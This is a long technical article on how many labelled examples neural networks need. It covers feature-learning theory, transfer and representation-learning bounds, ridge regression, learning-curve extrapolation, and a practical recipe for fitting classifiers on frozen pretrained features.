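The method requires H to have rank r, a condition that Damian and colleagues call non-degeneracy. It means that the function's average curvature involves every hidden direction. Some simple functions violate this condition, such as the label z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where z = u·x. Its second derivative, 12z² − 12, averages exactly zero because z² averages 1. The function's upward and downward curvature cancel, so the gradient step contains no signal about u at the scale of 1/√d.

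Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for such functions which suggests that gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples. At p = 4 this is d², no more than before, but at p = 8 it is d⁴, or 10^12 for 1,000 inputs. The proof covers only *correlational* learners, which use the data only to estimate, with a small error, how strongly the label correlates with functions of the input. It allows the worst possible errors, whereas the errors from a real sample are random, so Damian and colleagues call the step from the theorem to gradient descent a heuristic.

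Later work showed that the heuristic fails when training reuses examples. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can then learn any polynomial of a single hidden direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. After one step on an example, the weights already depend on its label. The second step on the same example passes that label through the unit's nonlinear function, so the gradient now contains terms such as y². For the polynomial above, the average second derivative of y² is 192, so the direction can be detected again. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) reports that two steps on the same examples are enough for some functions that single-pass training learns only slowly.

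Training that uses each example only once does need many examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved this in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* for plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard method that updates the weights after each example or small group of examples. Their proof doesn't rely on the correlational heuristic. If k is the lowest order at which the target's derivative has a nonzero average, the method needs at least about d^(k−1) examples when k is 2 or more. For the polynomial above, k is 4, so the method needs about d³ examples, or a billion for 1,000 inputs. With such a weak gradient signal, the weights move almost at random and rarely come near the hidden direction. Most practical training on labelled data passes over the examples many times, so Lee and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to it.

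Transfer can also get around this problem. In another experiment, Damian and colleagues pretrained a network on a function with a quadratic and a cubic term, then retrained the head on z³ − 3z, whose average Hessian is zero. With d² or more pretraining examples, a handful of target examples gave better than trivial predictions. With d or fewer pretraining examples, the new head needed about d³ target examples. Pretraining had taught the network a direction that a gradient step on the target task alone could not have found.

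### Features built from features

One hidden layer is enough for all these tasks, so they can't show why deep networks need their depth. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial task with layers of features. Each class can appear as any of m groups of s high-level features, as a dog might appear in several combinations of head and body. Each high-level feature can appear as any of m groups of lower-level features, and so on through L levels. These alternative groups are called *synonyms* because exchanging them doesn't change the class. The rules that assign groups to classes and features are random, and the learner is given only the lowest-level features and the class.

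With 10 classes, m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, each input is a string of 8 symbols, and there are 100 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks learn such tasks only after training on a substantial share of all possible inputs. Networks with more layers than the task has levels needed about

n_c · m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. Here that is 10,000. Deep networks in the lazy regime, whose features hardly change, did not get this benefit, even when their architecture matched the structure of the task.

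The formula again comes from comparing signal with noise. Symbol pairs that are synonyms are equally common within any class, so a network can recognise them by counting how often each pair appears in each class. With 10 symbols and 10,000 examples, a given pair appears at a given position in a given class about 10 times, so chance shifts the count by about a third. The true differences between pairs that are not synonyms are also about a third, so with fewer examples the noise hides them. In trained networks, the hidden layers stopped reacting to swapped synonyms at the same training set size at which the test error fell, which agrees with this explanation.

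Given the highest-level features, a network would have very little left to learn. Each of the 10 classes has 10 possible pairs of these features, so a head would only have to assign 100 pairs to their classes, whereas learning the whole task takes 10,000 examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues also removed the link between low-level symbols and classes but kept the hierarchy. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. As with the average Hessian, a network can learn good features only if a simple statistic of the labelled data contains information about them.

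In this model, the layers learn to ignore synonyms at every level at about the same training size. This seems to conflict with Asano and colleagues' finding that early layers needed far fewer images than late ones. A likely reason is that the model's low-level symbols get their meaning only from the class labels, whereas edges and textures occur in every photograph and a network can learn them without labels.

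Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that learning CIFAR-10 takes 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is in line with what modern networks need. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and the range is wide because the number of synonyms is a guess. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) points out that their formula is based on experiments and a heuristic argument.

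The number of examples needed also depends on the architecture. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) scattered s₀ blank positions around each feature, so that small shifts don't affect the class. Convolutional networks then needed about (s₀ + 1)² times as many examples, regardless of depth. For networks that had to learn separate filters for each position, the factor was (s₀ + 1)^L, where L is the number of levels in the hierarchy. With three levels and three blanks per feature, the factors are 16 for convolutional networks and 64 for the others.

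### An advantage in computing time

These results all assume a particular input distribution. Barzilai (2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that learned features can beat fixed ones whatever the distribution. The inputs are strings of m³ bits, divided into m blocks. Each block has a hidden list of required bit values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its whole list. The same class of functions appears in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026), which established a similar gap for a specially designed algorithm instead of a neural network.

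Barzilai trains a two-layer network much as Damian and colleagues did, with one gradient step on the hidden layer and then a fit of the head. The gradient step makes some units approximately count how many of a block's requirements an input violates. Training time grows roughly like exp(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Any fixed list of features on which a linear head could represent all these functions must grow in length like 2^(cm) for some constant c, which is far larger than exp(m^(2/3)) when m is large.

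This gap is in computing time and the number of features, and the theorem doesn't show that fixed features need more examples. In principle, few examples are enough. For m = 10, an input has 1,000 bits, and a list can require a 1, require a 0 or ignore each bit, so there are at most 3^1000 possible functions. By a standard bound, about 11,000 examples would bring the error below 10%, given a computer that could search through all these functions. A very long list of features is slow to compute, but it doesn't by itself raise the number of labels a head needs, as Zeiler and Fergus's probe on Caltech-101 showed.

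## Estimating how many labels a new classifier needs

The 81 examples for the head in Damian and colleagues' artificial task only show how the requirement scales. An estimate for a real task must also account for label noise. The calculation is short for a head fitted by least squares.

### The k/n rule

Suppose a frozen feature transformation outputs k features, and the label of each example is

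y = w·φ(x) + noise

Here w holds the true weights, and the noise has mean 0 and variance σ². Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels.

Treat the n training labels as one point in a space of n dimensions. The predictions that the head can make for these examples fill a flat, k-dimensional part of that space, and least squares picks the point there that is nearest to the labels. Without noise, the labels would already lie in the flat part. Noise pushes them away from their true position, with an average squared size of σ² along each of the n dimensions. Least squares removes the noise in the n − k dimensions outside the flat part and keeps the noise in the k dimensions inside it. The squared errors of the n predictions therefore add up to kσ² on average, or per example

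excess error ≈ σ²k/n

With 10 features and 1,000 labels, the *excess error*, meaning the error above that of the best possible head on the same features, is 1% of the noise variance. If the features lack information the task requires, even the best head does badly, and more labels don't help.

The derivation measures error on the training inputs. Error is higher on new inputs, because the training set may vary little in some directions. For normally distributed features, Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, gives the excess error on new inputs as exactly σ²k/(n − k − 1). No other distribution can bring it below σ²k/(n − k + 1). With ten labels per feature, the simple rule, σ²k/n, is about 10% too low. With 10 features and 20 labels, it gives 0.5σ², while the exact value is 1.1σ². With 12 labels, the exact value is 10σ².

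Mourtada also proved that least squares has the smallest worst-case error of any method if the true weights could be anything. Reducing that error further therefore requires some knowledge about the weights.

### Adding the cost of learning the features

The k/n rule assumes perfect features. Du, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, added the error that comes from having learned them. They train one shared feature transformation on T source tasks with n₁ examples each, freeze it, and fit a new head on n₂ target labels. Leaving out constants and setting the noise variance to 1, the excess error on the target task is at most about

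C(Φ)/(n₁T) + k/n₂

C(Φ) measures how large and varied the set Φ of candidate feature transformations is. The source term, C(Φ)/(n₁T), accounts for the error from learning the transformation, and all n₁T source examples help to reduce it. The target term, k/n₂, accounts for the error from fitting the head, as in the k/n rule. More target labels reduce only this term, because the features are frozen.

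In the linear case, the feature transformation is a matrix of dk numbers that turns d inputs into k features, so C(Φ) is about dk. With d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100 and n₁ = 10,000, the source term is 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01. With n₂ = 1,000 target labels, the target term is 10/1,000 = 0.01, for a total of 0.02. Training from scratch fits 1,000 weights and has an excess error of 1,000/n, so it would need 50,000 labels to do as well.

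| Target labels with transfer | Excess error | Labels needed from scratch for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 9,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 90,900 |
| 100,000 | 0.0101 | 99,000 |

At 100 labels, transfer reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 91. At 100,000, training from scratch is slightly better, because the frozen features have an error of 0.01 that more target labels can't remove.

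The full theorem multiplies the source term by a logarithm, which is at least 9.2 for these numbers. If that factor is not just an artifact of the proof, the total at 1,000 labels is about 0.1 instead of 0.02, and training from scratch would match that total with about 10,000 labels.

### Which source tasks are good enough

The bound holds only if one set of k features (here, k = 10) suits every source task and the target. It also requires *task diversity*, meaning that the ideal head weights of the 100 source tasks together use all ten directions of feature space about equally. If none of the source tasks uses the tenth feature, they provide no signal for learning it, so training on them doesn't help with a target task that depends on it.

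The source inputs also have to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. If they have only a tenth of the target inputs' variance in some direction, the source term can grow tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 in the example. Studio photographs may fail this condition for a task on night-time street scenes, even if both show the same objects.

Du and colleagues point out that one source dataset with many classes can replace many separate tasks, as long as the classes are diverse. The theory can then apply to pretraining on ImageNet alone.

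*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a nonlinear network trained by gradient descent. The labels depend only on the signs of r hidden weighted sums of the input coordinates. Two examples with the same r signs have the same label in every task, while two with different signs have the same label in about half the tasks. Training on many tasks therefore gives examples with the same signs similar representations. After this pretraining, the number of labels a new task needs doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates. In a simulation with 32 coordinates and three hidden sums, splitting a fixed number of examples among more tasks brought the network closer to the directions that define those sums. With high probability, pretraining on one randomly drawn task does not guarantee that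 the network finds all the directions.

Earlier theory was less favourable. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, assumed only that the source and target tasks come at random from the same pool. With n examples per task, their bound is of order

1/√T + 1/√n

With 100 source tasks, 1/√T is 0.1 however many examples each task has. To see why more examples may not help, suppose every task consists of a single input and its label. A thousand examples of one task are then a thousand copies of the same pair, and only new tasks add information. The assumption that tasks are drawn at random doesn't exclude this case, so no proof can do better from that assumption alone. Du and colleagues' conditions do exclude it, because a single input can't cover the variation in the target inputs. Only their bound improves with more examples per task,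 though the two bounds measure error differently, so 0.1 and 0.01 aren't strictly comparable.

Du and colleagues still require n₁ to be well above d, so that each source task has enough examples to be learned alone. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) showed that good linear features can be learned from as few as k + 2 examples per task, or 12 for 10 features, if some head on the right features classifies every example correctly. However, the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with k. A new task also still needs about k/ε² labels to bring its head within ε of the best possible error rate, or about 1,000 labels for 10 features and ε = 0.1.

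When t tasks train together, they find that each one needs on the order of

(dk/t + k)/ε²

examples. This is Baxter's a + b/n, with a = k/ε² for the head and b = dk/ε² for the shared features. In the worst case, sharing brings no saving at all until there are more tasks than features.

### Two thousand features and two hundred labels

A head can work with far fewer labels than weights, as the Caltech-101 probe showed. People succeed with, say, 200 labels on 2,048 features. The k/n rule doesn't apply there, because with fewer labels than features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. The k/ε² requirement gives about 200,000 labels for ε = 0.1, a thousand times as many as they used.

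Both calculations allow the weights to be anything, and in practice they are restricted. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty to the least-squares objective, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights. To see what this does, split the variation in the features into perpendicular directions with variances s₁, s₂ and so on. Compared with least squares, ridge regression multiplies the fitted weight along direction i by sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ). The noise then contributes about

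(σ²/n) · Σ (sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ))²

The sum replaces k and is one version of the *effective dimension* of the features. A direction counts as nearly one feature if its variance is much larger than λ, and as almost none if its variance is much smaller.

For example, suppose 10 of the 2,048 directions have a variance of 1 and the other 2,038 have a variance of 0.001. With λ = 0.1, each high-variance direction counts as 0.83 and each low-variance one as 0.0001. The total is about 8.5, so with 200 labels the noise adds about 0.04σ².

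However, ridge regression shrinks the weights along the strong directions by 9% and those along the weak ones by 99%. If the label depends on a weak direction, the head will miss that dependence almost entirely. Keeping the weights small therefore assumes that the label depends mainly on the directions where the features vary most. Mourtada notes that guarantees for ridge regression depend on the variances of the features and the size of the true weights, and not explicitly on the number of features.

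Maurer and colleagues use a simpler measure of effective dimension, the sum of the variances divided by the largest one, which is about 12 in this example. They also show that if the tasks depend on K shared features and the inputs have effective dimension D, learning those features from enough source tasks multiplies the error bound by √(K/D). For K = 10 and D = 1,000, the bound is a tenth as large, or the same size with a hundredth of the labels. If D is close to K, learning shared features improves the bound very little.

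Pretraining can lower the effective dimension without removing any features. Suppose it multiplies a useful feature by 10. The head then needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, and the penalty on that weight falls to a hundredth. Features that were useful for the source tasks therefore incur a small penalty, while the penalty for using the others stays high. Du and colleagues proved a bound for this case too, with no limit on the number of features. The target-task part of the error falls like √(s_max/n₂), where s_max is the largest variance of the inputs. From scratch, the error falls like √(s_sum/n₂), where s_sum is the sum of all the variances. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor as large as the effective dimension of the inputs, provided that the ideal predictors for the source tasks lie close to a few shared directions.

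### When compressing the features helps

One can discard weak directions instead of shrinking the weights along them. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) calculated when this helps. In their model, pretraining is *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The learner keeps the m strongest directions and fits a least-squares head on them, using separate labelled data.

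Their main example has 500 features. One direction has a variance of 5 and all the others have a variance of 1. The label depends only on the strong direction, and the squared length of the true weights is nine times the noise variance. Each direction the learner keeps adds noise, as in the k/n rule, and each one it discards may contain some of the signal, because PCA finds the strong direction only approximately. They found three regimes:

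- *Few unlabelled inputs and few labels:* it is best to keep almost everything. By their formula, the squared overlap between the estimated and the true direction is 0.31 with 100 unlabelled inputs, 0.75 with 500 and 0.95 with 3,000. Below about 30 inputs it is zero.
- *Many unlabelled inputs and few labels:* it is best to keep only one or a few directions.
- *Many labels:* it is best to keep almost everything again, because the labels suffice to fit all the weights.

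Their formulas also show where compression stops helping. Keeping all 500 directions becomes better than compressing at about 1,000 labels with 1,000 unlabelled inputs, and at about 1,800 labels with 3,000 unlabelled inputs. If the labels are nine times noisier, the switch comes at about 12,000 labels, so noisy labels are a good reason to compress.

The model also gives an estimate of how much unlabelled data replaces one label. If the learner keeps a single direction, the error in that direction adds about 1,400/n_u to the excess error, where n_u is the number of unlabelled inputs and the noise variance is 1. Fitting the one remaining weight to n_l labels adds about 1.5/n_l when n_u is around 3,000. With 3,000 unlabelled inputs and 20 labels, one more label lowers the error as much as 23 more unlabelled inputs. At 100 labels, one more label and one more unlabelled input lower the error by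 about the same amount, and at 200 labels, one more unlabelled input lowers it as much as four more labels. These ratios favour unlabelled data more than those for most real tasks would, because here the label depends only on the direction that PCA is designed to find.

Njaradi and colleagues also tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout pretraining. They compressed the smallest model's 512 features and trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labels, copies that had trained for longer did best with stronger compression, as the theory predicts. But with about 100 labels, the best number of directions was high again, which they attribute to the sentiment signal lying mostly outside the strongest directions.

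The best size also varied greatly between tasks. Averaged over model copies and training-set sizes, it was 432 of the 512 directions for one language-inference task, 327 for sentiment and 14 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. When the researchers corrupted 80% of the sentiment labels, the best size for that task fell from 327 to 154. Tuning the size always matched or beat using all the features, but this is weak evidence that tuning helps. The researchers picked whichever of 14 sizes scored best on the validation sentences, and the full size was one of the 14, so tuning was unlikely to do worse. Measuring the final accuracy on other examples would give a fairer test.

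### Extrapolating the learning curve

For a real task, nobody knows the noise, the effective dimension or the error of the best possible head in advance. Statisticians usually plan sample sizes with a power calculation, but *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that this doesn't work for classifiers. The alternative is to train the head on a quarter, a half and all of the available labels, measure each error on the same held-out examples, and extend the curve. The usual formula is a power law:

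error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

The floor a is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Each doubling of n reduces the error by 2^(−c) times as much as the previous doubling did.

Suppose the error is 24.0% with 100 labels, 18.0% with 200 and 14.4% with 400. The first doubling removed 6.0 points and the second removed 3.6, or 0.6 times as many. If each doubling continues to remove 0.6 times as many points as the last, the next two will remove 2.2 and 1.3 points, and all future doublings together will remove 5.4. The error will then approach 9.0%. Reaching 12% will take about 890 labels in total, and this head can't reach 8% on these features with any number of labels.

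Three measurements determine three unknowns exactly, so no data are left to check the fit, and small measurement errors have large effects. An error rate near 14% measured on 500 test examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The table shows the effect of the last measurement being off by just 0.6 points.

| Measured error with 400 labels | Estimated floor | Labels needed to reach 12% |
|---|---|---|
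| 13.8% | 4.0% | 590 |
| 14.4% | 9.0% | 890 |
| 15.0% | 12.0% | no number is enough |

Testing all three heads on the same examples helps, because much of the measurement error then cancels. It also helps to average over several random subsets at the smaller sizes and to choose c in advance. The k/n rule corresponds to c = 1, and bounds based on the size of the weights often give c = 0.5. With the two larger training sets from the example, c = 1 gives an estimate of 1,200 labels and c = 0.5 gives 760. Both rates come from theory about squared error, so they are only a guide for classification.

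The choice of formula also matters. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) considers curves with two, three and four parameters, and three measurements are too few to determine a curve with four. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) models the range with few examples separately from the range with many, since a power law that fits one may not fit the other. This is a particular problem for small labelled sets, where all the measurements lie in the range with few examples.

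Even with a lot of data, a curve that predicts accuracy well can give a poor estimate of the labels needed. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) fitted four kinds of curve to networks trained on up to 600,000 ImageNet images and used them to estimate how many images it would take to reach 67% accuracy. The true number was 900,000. The curves predicted the accuracy at that size to within 1 to 6%, but their estimates of the number of images were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Learning curves are nearly flat at this point, so a small error in predicted accuracy leads to a large error in the number of images.

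The power law usually underestimated the data needed. When fitted to a tenth of ImageNet, it typically mispredicted accuracy by about 24 points, compared with 3 for a curve based on the arctangent, which usually overestimated the data needed. Fitting both therefore gives a rough range. However, these results come from training all the layers, so the numbers may not carry over to a head on frozen features.

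Some learning curves don't fall steadily. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for 24 standard methods on tabular data, without deep features. About 14% of the curves either rose somewhere or improved unevenly enough to break the usual pattern of diminishing returns. Power laws fitted these curves much worse than the others. The share was 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a method closely related to least squares, 17% for a ridge classifier, and 5.3% for logistic regression, which is about what false alarms alone could produce in their test. They ran each method with its default settings, and careful tuning might remove some of the problems.

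For linear discriminant analysis, the error peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of features. Mourtada's formula has the same peak for least squares, since n − k − 1 approaches zero there. If someone fits a head on 2,048 features by plain least squares with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, they could therefore see the error rise and conclude that more labels hurt. A well-chosen ridge penalty usually removes the peak.

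Lucas and colleagues recommend collecting data in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each one. They also add a safety margin, learned from earlier tasks, to correct for the power law's optimism. In the example above, this would mean labelling perhaps 200 more images instead of the full 490 estimated from the curve, then comparing the measured error at 600 labels with the predicted error of about 13%.

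## Training only the last layer on a small labelled set

Every point on a learning curve is the accuracy of a trained head, so an estimate of the labels needed is only as good as the procedure that trains the heads. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a pretrained model and remove its head.
2. Run every labelled image through the frozen model once and store the features.
3. Put the features on a common scale.
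4. Fit a simple head to the stored features, either a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights or a nearest-class-mean rule.
5. Choose the strength of the penalty by *cross-validation*: fit on part of the training images, test on the rest, then rotate the parts.
6. Measure accuracy on images that played no role in the earlier steps.

### Model, features and scale

The choice of model usually matters most. In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of head to frozen features from six models. On a task with 200 bird species and about 30 training photographs of each, the head correctly identified the species in 64.5% of new photographs using 2,048 features from ResNet-50, and in 87.7% using only 384 features from a small version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels. It is therefore worth running steps 2 to 5 for several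 models and keeping the one with the best cross-validated accuracy.

Most recent image models are *vision transformers*, which cut an image into patches and process them together with one extra position, the CLS token. The final output at that position describes the whole image, and people normally use it as the feature list. For a convolutional network, they normally use the last convolutional layer's output, averaged over all positions.

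*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) and *CanViT* (2026) both describe saving the features to disk and training heads on them. The only complication is that each randomly cropped or flipped copy of an image needs its own pass through the network. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that training the head on five altered copies of each image raised accuracy by at most half a point, so cropping and flipping are optional.

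The scale of the features matters because a penalty on the weights, as in ridge regression, favours features with large values. Kumar and colleagues subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Another common method scales each image's feature list to length 1. In the tests of Tian and colleagues, this raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points with one labelled image per class, and by 0.3 to 1.6 points with five. Dividing by the standard deviation may have a drawback, because it can shrink useful features that pretraining enlarged. Cross-validation can show which method suits a given model. Any means and standard deviations should come from the training images alone.

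### Two simple heads

The nearest-class-mean head has nothing to tune. *ShellfishNet* (2026) gives a typical recipe: scale every feature list to length 1, average the lists within each class, scale the averages to length 1, and assign a new image to the class whose average points in the most similar direction. This is a linear head too. If μ_c is the average of class c, then

−½‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² = μ_c·φ(x) − ½‖μ_c‖² − ½‖φ(x)‖²

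The last term is the same for every class, so the nearest average belongs to the class with the highest value of μ_c·φ(x) − ½‖μ_c‖², a linear score whose weights are the class average μ_c.

Logistic regression, the usual alternative, turns the scores into probabilities and minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(correct class of image i) + (λ/2)·‖W‖²

The first term rewards high probabilities for the right classes, and the second penalises large weights. When λ is very large and the classes are equally common, each class's weights shrink to a small multiple of the difference between its average and the overall average, so the head behaves much like the nearest-class-mean rule. When λ is small, the head can use any direction that happens to separate the training images. λ therefore largely determines how much the head relies on information in the data beyond the class averages.

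The best classifier depends on the number of labels. Tian and colleagues found that with one image per class, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour rule did about equally well once the features were scaled to length 1. With five images per class, logistic regression was clearly better.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes a simple way to choose λ with 50 ImageNet images per class: hold out 10% of the images, try three values of λ, and refit the head on all 50,000 images with the best one. With one image per class, nothing is left to hold out, so λ has to come from other tasks, which seems to reduce accuracy only a little. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) chose one setting for 11 data sets by averaging validation accuracy over ten of them. Choosing it with only a few validation images per class changed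 no average by more than 0.3 points.

### Ten classes with twenty images each

Suppose someone has 200 labelled images, 20 for each of 10 classes, and chooses a mid-sized vision transformer with 768 features. The stored features are a table of 200 × 768 numbers, which takes up less than a megabyte. The head has 7,690 adjustable numbers, far more than the 200 labels, so the k/n rule doesn't apply and training relies heavily on the penalty to limit overfitting.

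Setting aside five images per class for testing would leave 15 per class for training and only 50 test images in total. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on m images is √(p(1 − p)/m), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. At 90% accuracy, the interval is about ±8 points with 50 test images and ±4 with 200.

Two layers of cross-validation allow all 200 images to serve as test images:

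- Split the images into five parts with four images of each class, and set one part aside.
- On the other 160 images, try seven values of λ with four-fold cross-validation, then refit with the best value and classify the 40 images set aside.
- Repeat for the other four parts, so that each image receives one prediction from a head that never trained on it.
- For the head to be used in practice, choose λ once more by five-fold cross-validation on all 200 images and refit.

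This takes 181 fits. Bensaid and colleagues report an average of 0.1 seconds per fit on stored features with one consumer graphics card, so all 181 would take about 18 seconds.

If 180 of the 200 predictions are right, the estimate is 90%, and the true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. The estimate tends to be slightly low, because the tested heads trained on 16 images per class instead of 20. The interval is slightly too narrow, because those heads shared most of their training images. The interval also doesn't show how much the result depends on which 20 images per class someone labelled. *ShellfishNet* measures this by repeating the test with 90 random draws of training images.

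Results for a single class are much less certain. If 18 of its 20 images are right, its true accuracy could be from about 70% to 97%. Comparing two heads is easier, because only the images they disagree on matter. Suppose head A is right on 12 images that head B gets wrong, and B is right on 6 that A gets wrong. A leads by 3 points, but the standard error of the difference is √18/200, or 2.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

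Two mistakes make the test accuracy look better than it is. Trying seven penalties and reporting the best test score uses the test images to choose the penalty, which is part of training. Putting photographs of the same object in both the training and the test part lets the head score well by recognising that particular object, so all photographs of an object should go in the same part.

### The evidence from 2013

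Zeiler and Fergus compared their frozen ImageNet features mostly with linear classifiers on hand-designed features, so the heads were about equally complex and the comparison was mainly between features. They also searched ImageNet for images that appeared in the target sets, found 44 from Caltech-101 and 243 from Caltech-256, and retrained the network without them.

On Caltech-101 with 15 training images per class, a classifier trained on a pretrained network's frozen features reached 83.8% accuracy, while the same network trained from scratch reached 22.8%. The often-quoted 61-point gap exaggerates the practical benefit of pretraining, because training a 60-million-weight network from scratch on 1,500 images was not the only alternative. An earlier method with hand-designed features reached 73.2% with the same 15 images per class, so the practical gain was closer to 11 points.

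The result on Caltech-256, a similar collection with 256 kinds of object, is more impressive. The best earlier method reached 55.2% accuracy with 60 training images per class. The frozen network beat that with six images per class, or about 1,500 labels instead of 15,000. It reached 65.7% with 15 images per class and 74.2% with 60. Quadrupling the labels from 15 to 60 per class added 8.5 points for the frozen network and 14.7 points for the best earlier method, which started much lower.

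Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, ran a similar test with their own copy of AlexNet and published the trained weights so that others could use the features. With one training image per class on Caltech-101, a linear classifier reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with about 1% for guessing. With 30 images per class, it reached 86.9%. To choose the penalty for the 30-image result, they fitted the classifier on 25 images per class and checked it on the other five. Features from the second-to-last hidden layer worked best. Those from the last hidden layer were usually one or two points worse, perhaps because that layer is more specialised for ImageNet's classes.

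The advantage was smaller when the target differed more from ImageNet's objects. On 397 kinds of scene, such as abbeys and diners, with 50 training images per class, the frozen features reached 40.9% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier method. Donahue and colleagues note that the same network with random weights did about as well as traditional hand-designed features.

The advantage shrinks further with more labels. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks as Generic Feature Extractors*, Hertel, Barth and colleagues (2017) froze the convolutional layers of a network much like AlexNet and retrained all three fully connected layers, which is more than a head in the sense used here. On CIFAR-100, with 500 training images per class, this gave 67.7% accuracy, against 63.7% for training every layer on CIFAR-100 itself. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 per class, training every layer was slightly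 better, at 90.0% against 89.1%.

### Few-shot learning without changing the features

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (MAML) takes a different approach to learning from few labels. It trains a network on many small practice tasks to find starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a handful of labelled images produce a good classifier for a new task. Every layer can change during those steps. One explanation for MAML's success was that its starting weights let the whole network adapt rapidly.

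In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues tested this by freezing layers. Their main benchmark was miniImageNet, a set of small images from 100 ImageNet classes. Each test task has five classes that the network didn't see in training, with one or five labelled images of each, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Their network had four convolutional layers and a head.

| What changes for a new task | 1 image per class | 5 images per class |
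|---|---|---|
| Every layer (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the head, in a network trained with MAML | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the head, during training as well | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing: compare features with those of the labelled images | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing, with untrained random features | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The head has to adapt in MAML because its outputs mean different things in different tasks. Its first output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next. The convolutional layers hardly changed. Raghu and colleagues compared each layer's output before and after adaptation on a scale where 1 means identical, and the similarity was above 0.9 for these layers and below 0.5 for the head. For the fourth row of the table, they removed the head and classified each new image by a vote among the labelled images, weighted by how similar their features were to those of the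 new image. This worked as well as adapting the whole network.

With five images per class, freezing the features lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, several times the variation between repeated runs, so adapting the other layers helped a little. The test favours frozen features because the new classes come from the same source as the practice classes and adaptation lasts only ten gradient steps. The result shows that MAML relied on good features for this kind of task, but a target further from the pretraining data might need more adaptation.

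Tian and colleagues dropped the practice tasks. They merged all the training classes into one classification problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, froze the features and fitted a logistic regression head for each new task. On miniImageNet, this gave 62.0% accuracy with one image per class and 79.6% with five. Among the methods in their comparison that used practice tasks and a network of the same size, the best reached 62.6% and 78.6%. With pretraining on ImageNet classes alone, their method also beat the best earlier results on most of ten quite different data sets, by an average of 7 points. It did worse on aircraft models, with 63.1% against 68.7%.

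The two studies reached different results on how well ordinary classification learns features. Raghu and colleagues found that it gave much worse features than MAML, with 39.7% accuracy against 48.4% at one image per class. Network size can't explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues also tried a four-layer network, with twice as many filters per layer, and reached 55.3%. Differences in the training settings are a more likely cause. The heads also differed, but a similarity rule and logistic regression should perform about equally well at one image per class.

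Tian and colleagues also found that labels in pretraining were hardly necessary. A larger network trained on the same images without labels reached 73.0% or 73.9% accuracy with five images per class, depending on the method, compared with 73.8% when it was trained with labels. With one image per class, the network trained with labels was 1.5 to 3.4 points more accurate.

### Frozen vision models in 2025 and 2026

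Models trained on far more images have since produced much better frozen features. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights that Meta trained without labels. A linear head on its frozen features reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.3% for DINOv2. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained to match images with their captions, reach 89.1% and 89.3%.

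These ImageNet scores come from heads trained on all 1.28 million labels, so they don't show how well a head does with few labels. DINOv3's pretraining data included the ImageNet images, without their labels. Siméoni and colleagues also chose each head's settings on the same validation images they used to score it. On a separately collected test set with the same classes, the gap almost disappears, with DINOv3 at 81.4% and the two caption-trained models both at 81.6%.

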